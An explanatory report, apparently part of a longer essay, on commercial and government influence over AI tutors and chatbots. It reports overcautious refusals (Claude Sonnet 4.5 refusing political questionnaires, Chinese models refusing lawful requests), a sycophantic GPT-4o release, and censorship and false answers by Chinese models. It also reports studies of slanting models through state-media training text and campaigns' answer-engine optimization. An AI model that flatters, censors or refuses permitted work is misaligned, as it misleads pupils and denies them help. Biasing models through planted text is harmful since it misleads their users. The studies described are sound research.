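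The companies also provide things that many schools and families could not otherwise afford. Williams (2026), in *AI Companies Are Preying on Under-Resourced Schools, Students Say*, reports critics' complaints that AI distracts from underfunding and understaffing. One critic, Boston high school senior Yeisbel Peña, says AI "just says 'yes,' constantly". But removing chatbots would not fix the shortage of homework help that Peña says leads pupils at his school to use them.

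Advertising pays for some of this access. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year, and argued that ads help keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about a dollar per user per year, though the average includes people who never see an ad. A school system could probably replace that income for its own pupils cheaply, which weakens the case for ads in lessons but not in a free product for adults.

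Finally, a public supplier would have motives of its own. A ministry does not need to sell products, but its leaders may want to win an election. A company that sells to many countries has some reason to avoid repeating any one government's views.

### What a school can ask for

A ban on advertising in school products is the easiest remedy, and some companies already follow one. The ban should cover the tutor company as well as the developer, since OpenAI's promises about ads in ChatGPT do not bind a firm that builds its own product on an OpenAI model. It should also cover payments for placement in the tutor's answers or library, because an employers' federation or a union that paid to have its history of a strike ranked first would do more harm than any banner ad.

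Pupils can partly protect themselves. Maier and colleagues found that asking a model to list every flight in a neutral table before choosing one cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten downloadable models. A pupil could similarly ask for a table of what each side in the strike offered and did. However, the models in the experiment were given both flights, and a table cannot include an arbitration offer that the tutor's sources leave out.

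Delaying each model update by two or three weeks, with notice of what is changing, seems better than having a school's contract freeze the model for a whole year. A freeze would give all pupils the same tutor, and an audit done in September would still apply in May. But the school would also keep the old model's mistakes and security flaws, and the developer might retire the model before the year was over. A school with a two-week delay would have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. During the delay, an auditor could put the same questions to the new version while posing as pupils with opposite opinions, which would catch both a new slant and a rise in sycophancy.

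The school can also require that the tutor be instructed to put accuracy before agreement, which made a considerable difference in Naveed and Fain's tests and costs almost nothing. It should expect some complaints that the tutor has become less pleasant, and should not let a satisfaction survey decide whether to renew the contract. The contract could also require the supplier to delete pupils' conversations after a fixed period, and before any sale of the company. Regular deletion is safer than a promise to delete later, because a bankrupt company may have nobody left to keep that promise.

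Non-profit suppliers are under less pressure to sell, but the model they build on still influences their products. Khan Academy is a charity, yet it built its AI tutor, Khanmigo, on OpenAI's models and later took support from Microsoft to make the teachers' version free. A public model such as Apertus avoids that dependence, but its quality is somewhat lower. For most schools, a commercial tutor under a strict contract is probably the more realistic choice, if the district is large enough to bargain or joins with others that are.

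## What happens when governments influence what AI systems say?

A strict contract gives a school some control over its supplier, but none over a government that wants the supplier's model to give different answers. Governments can publish large amounts of online text that models learn from, give developers orders, or pressure them with contracts and threats. There is good evidence that state-written text changes models' answers, and that Chinese models avoid subjects the Communist Party censors. So far there is little sign that pressure from the US government has changed what American chatbots say about politics.

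### State media in the training text

A government may influence models it has no power to regulate. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) tested this in six linked studies, five of them mainly about China.

Researchers compared the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, looking for shared runs of five words. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, which is roughly 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The share of matches reached 24% among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions. For a model that learns Chinese from this collection, state-written text therefore makes up a far larger share of the material about politics than of the material about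 most other subjects.

Commercial developers rarely publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models indirectly, by giving each one the first half of a phrase distinctive of Chinese state media and checking whether it produced the second half. The models did so 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. A model is unlikely to complete a distinctive phrase by chance, so the phrases it completed were probably in its training data.

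The next study tested whether training on such text changes a model's answers. The researchers further trained Llama 2, an older Meta model that anyone can download, on state-coordinated news. They compared its answers about Chinese politics with those of the original model. If the extra training had no effect, each version would have given the more pro-government answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 documents, the retrained version did so nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, especially those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

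This is the best evidence of causation, because the researchers added the text themselves. But Llama 2 is small and old, and a commercial developer's post-training might weaken or strengthen the effect. The remaining studies therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine people compared pairs of answers to the same questions about China, one given in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of the pairs. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions and was stronger in larger models.

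Finally, the researchers asked AI models about the governments of 37 countries, each with one dominant language, in that language and in English. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government compared with those in English. In countries with very free media, the answers differed little between languages, or were slightly more critical in the local one.

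Waight and colleagues describe this last result as correlational. Countries that control their media differ from the rest in many ways, and their citizens may write more warmly about the government for other reasons. The Chinese studies make media control a likely explanation, but they cannot show that it works the same way in all 37 countries.

If a British school lets a pupil newly arrived from Chengdu use its AI history tutor in Chinese, she may get a more favourable account of the Communist Party than a classmate using it in English, even if the school, the tutor company and the developer all wanted a neutral lesson. The Chinese government need not have had AI in mind when it wrote the articles the model learned from, but it now has a reason to, as does any other government with a large press office. Publishing articles to influence AI should work less well in Spanish, because some twenty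 countries use the language and no single government controls much of the text.

### Campaigns and chatbots in 2026

American political campaigns have begun to try something similar. They have reason to, since people ask chatbots about elections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election.

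About six months before the November 2026 midterm elections, the news site NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen political strategists about "answer-engine optimization", the attempt to get favourable material into chatbots' answers. American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group, had started publishing its research on Republican candidates' weaknesses in a form that AI systems can easily search. Strategists also advised candidates to state their background and policies plainly on their websites and repeat them on many platforms. Google's Gemini reportedly relies more on YouTube than its rivals do, and Grok more on X. Wikipedia also matters, but campaigns find it harder to edit.

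Other groups first wanted to know what chatbots were saying about candidates. Two former analysts for Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign built Caucus AI, which records what Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT say about candidates in each state and which sources they use. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes a similar tool, CampSight, from Run for Something, a progressive group that had tried to find out what ChatGPT was saying about its roughly 400 endorsed candidates.

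It is unclear whether any of this changed many answers. The developers told NOTUS that they train their models to resist manipulation, and the strategists said their work was at a very early stage. The wording of the question may matter more. When a reporter asked ChatGPT about the crime record of Roy Cooper, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, it gave the views of both his critics and his supporters. When the reporter asked whether moderate Republicans should support Cooper, it called him "a poor fit".

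Political campaigns mostly try to influence what a chatbot finds when it searches the web, and those results can change within days. State media in the training text may affect a chatbot's answers until the developer trains a new model. The law barely regulates either kind of influence. According to Deseret News (2026), 29 American states ban political deepfakes or require campaigns to disclose them, but these laws do not cover how a chatbot describes a candidate. The same article quotes a political consultant who asked ChatGPT in 2024 whom a "MAGA Republican" should vote for. It recommended a candidate based on an endorsement the candidate did not have.

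When a campaign publishes slanted material, an opposing campaign can publish a reply, which a chatbot may also find. A government that controls the press can block such replies, so its influence is more worrying than a campaign's, even when both use the same technique.

### Comparing models by country

Governments that regulate developers can affect a model more directly. Comparing models from different countries is one way to look for this influence. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the study was about politics. In a new conversation, the researchers showed each model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the description portrayed the person. Asking for a description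 is closer to what a pupil does than giving the model a political questionnaire, since pupils often ask who somebody was.

Both the language of the question and the model's origin affected how favorably models described political figures. American models asked in English and Chinese models asked in Chinese differed most over well-known figures. The American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

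Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values more than other American models did, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model leaned towards economic planning and Alibaba's towards sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at the domestic market and Alibaba at an international one. The two companies have the same regulator, so government orders cannot explain the difference between their models.

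The study's design cannot separate the effects of government orders, company choices and the text available in a language, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes. The paper's title is therefore somewhat stronger than its evidence. A model may also write a neutral description of Mao and then grade it as positive, so the scores mix how a model describes a person with how it grades that description. The researchers ran the tests in late 2024, before President Trump's order on "woke AI", and companies have since replaced the models they tested.

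### What Chinese models refuse and omit

A narrower test can give better evidence about cause. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. Most of the models date from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025. Many questions were about people and events that the Chinese government has censored on social media or Wikipedia.

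| Model | Share of answers in Chinese that were refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

Some answers the Chinese models did give were worse than a refusal. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said the government manages the internet lawfully to keep it clean. A pupil would probably catch the first error if she looked Liu up, but, as with the strike lesson, nothing in the second answer would show her that something is missing. The accuracy figures are less striking than the refusal figures. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at around 8%, were within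 the American models' range of 6% to 10%.

Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than government influence. If the Chinese models refused because Chinese websites lack the information, they should refuse much less often in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, or built for customers with other interests, the gap with American models should remain on less sensitive subjects, but it shrank considerably on 30 such questions.

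The timing is also consistent with regulation causing the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But this is only one model, and its academic origins may explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation was the cause. However, the regulator publicly credited a 2025 campaign with getting companies to block politically sensitive content more accurately. Together, this evidence makes government orders the most likely main cause, even without an experiment.

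More recent tests suggest that the pattern has lasted. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) separated requests to express an opinion from requests to help people act together. Chinese models refused requests for help with collective action substantially more often, even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors of Chinese social media similarly tolerated much criticism but deleted posts that might bring people onto the streets. The models allowed less criticism than those censors did, refusing 42% of anti-government requests even when collective action was unlikely. A pupil who asked one of them how workers organise a strike would probably get less help than one who asked for an opinion about strikes.

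A model's refusals are evidence of censorship only if it answers comparable questions about other subjects. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) checked this by giving 19 models 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Ten models treated these claims much like other political claims. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with them than with harmless political claims (83% against 70%), which suggests a general caution about politics. Censorship explained part of the low willingness to help in models from two Chinese labs.

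Counting refusals can miss censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwan and found both "hard" censorship, where the model refuses to answer, and "soft" censorship, where it evades the question. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that Chinese models that interpret images have shifted from refusing to discuss sensitive subjects towards presenting them in the state's terms. China limits how often models may refuse to discuss its political system, which gives developers a reason to make this change. A falling refusal rate could therefore mean that censorship has become harder to detect.

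The same paper found that a model's origin and the language of the question independently affect its answers, which supports treating state media and orders to developers as separate influences. State media mainly affects the answers of an American model asked in Chinese, while orders to developers mainly affect those of a Chinese model asked in English. Both affect the answers a pupil in Shanghai gets.

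Schools outside China might use a Chinese model because it is cheap and they can run it themselves. Running it themselves would avoid any filter the developer adds to its online service, but not any censorship the model learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research finding that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. A tutoring company could build on one of those smaller models without realising that its product's censorship came from R1.

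### Did American chatbots move to the right?

The American government has no licensing system like China's, but it is a large customer, and President Trump's order of July 2025 required the AI systems that it buys to be neutral. If developers had changed their main products to please the administration, the chatbots' answers should have moved to the right.

In about autumn 2025, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested whether chatbots' political leanings had shifted. The researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a Pew Research Center quiz, asked each question three times, and compared the answers with results David Rozado had collected earlier. Of the five mainstream chatbots, only Grok had clearly moved right. The others still leaned left when they answered, but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused.

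Grok's shift appears to be the work of its owner, Elon Musk. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day a new version named low birth rates instead. Grok still came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz, so changing individual answers had not made its politics consistent.

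The two chatbots built for conservative social media sites show how much the method of steering matters. Gab trained its chatbot, Arya, to give conservative answers, and it almost always did, but it contradicted itself on 42.5% of the questions. Truth Social's chatbot cited only a few outlets, most of them conservative, yet its answers were left of centre on both quizzes. Controlling a chatbot's sources does not guarantee control of its opinions, at least on questions this general.

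The Brookings test is only modest evidence that the order had no effect. It took place a few months after the order, before the budget office had told agencies how to apply it. It also relied on questionnaires, which are a poor guide to what a model says in lessons. Government pressure might also make a developer more cautious without making its model more conservative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer far more often than the version before it, which would not register as a move to the right. Anthropic may have had other reasons for that change, but an audit for government influence should check whether models have stopped discussing some subjects as well as whether their answers have shifted.

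Officials can also threaten AI companies that don't sell to the government. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from several AI companies after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on a question about antisemitism. Two free speech experts consulted for Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* thought the companies had a strong legal position. They relied on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech they dislike. But a company has to go to court to use that protection, and one that would rather avoid the trouble can quietly change its chatbot's answer without many people knowing why.

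### The Anthropic ruling

The most serious clash so far between an American developer and the government is about weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the Defense Department's systems posed a supply chain risk, and the department soon ordered its removal within 180 days.

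Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that his action under one of them was unconstitutional retaliation, as *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts. It was published by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his action under the other law by two votes to one, a decision CCIA criticizes.

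That law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant this to cover hostile powers. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that a good motive makes no difference. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these have more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The company said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not be expected to keep using an old one forever.

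The majority had a reasonable concern that an army needs to know its software will work during an operation. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in one operation had already left officials unsure. But every developer trains its models, so the same reasoning would cover any company that refused a contract term. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. She would have limited the law to deceptive and subversive acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its own terms.

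The ruling matters for schools because the court treated a developer's continuing power over its model as a risk to any customer who depends on the model. A ministry that puts one company's tutor in every classroom depends on that tutor in much the same way. However, the ruling does not let officials rewrite Claude's account of a strike, and the 2018 law covers what federal agencies and their contractors use, not what schools buy.

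The ruling on Anthropic's free-speech claim may matter more for political content. The majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. A future administration could make its own definition of neutrality an essential term and offer the same defence. To use this law, it would still have to show a risk to national security, which would be much harder for a history lesson than for a weapon.

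The decision may not stand. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Governments and companies compared

Governments and companies can produce the same slanted answer, but people have different ways of discovering it and escaping it.

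| Source of the slant | Who can detect it | Who can leave | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media in the training text | Researchers who compare answers across languages | Few people, because rival models learn from much the same web | Developers, by changing the mix of text |
| Orders to developers | Anyone who can compare domestic and foreign models | People who can reach a foreign model | Courts and voters, if they are independent of the government |
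| Contracts and threats | The public if the terms are open, hardly anyone if the pressure is private | Customers of companies that resist | Courts, the legislature or the next government |
| A company acting alone | Auditors who compare versions and competitors | Adults, but seldom pupils | The company, or a regulator with legal powers |

An auditor who finds a new slant usually will not know who wanted it. Comparing several companies' products can help. When Grok moved right and its rivals did not, the likely explanation was a decision at xAI. If competing products all dropped the same subject within a few weeks, government pressure would be a better guess, although a change in a shared source could have the same effect.

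People can escape one company's influence more easily than a government's, because a company acting alone cannot stop its competitors from offering different answers. China's government can block competing systems, and has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. This is the strongest reason to fear government influence over AI more than a company's. Pupils benefit less than adults from being able to switch systems, because they seldom choose their tutor.

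A government's decision can be easier to overturn than a company's if the courts are independent. Anthropic was able to sue the Defense Department, but a parent who dislikes a change to Claude's constitution has nobody to sue. The lawsuit also made public the government's demands and some of Anthropic's methods, because each side had a reason to expose the other. In El Salvador, xAI and the government are developing the school system together, so neither has much reason to expose the other.
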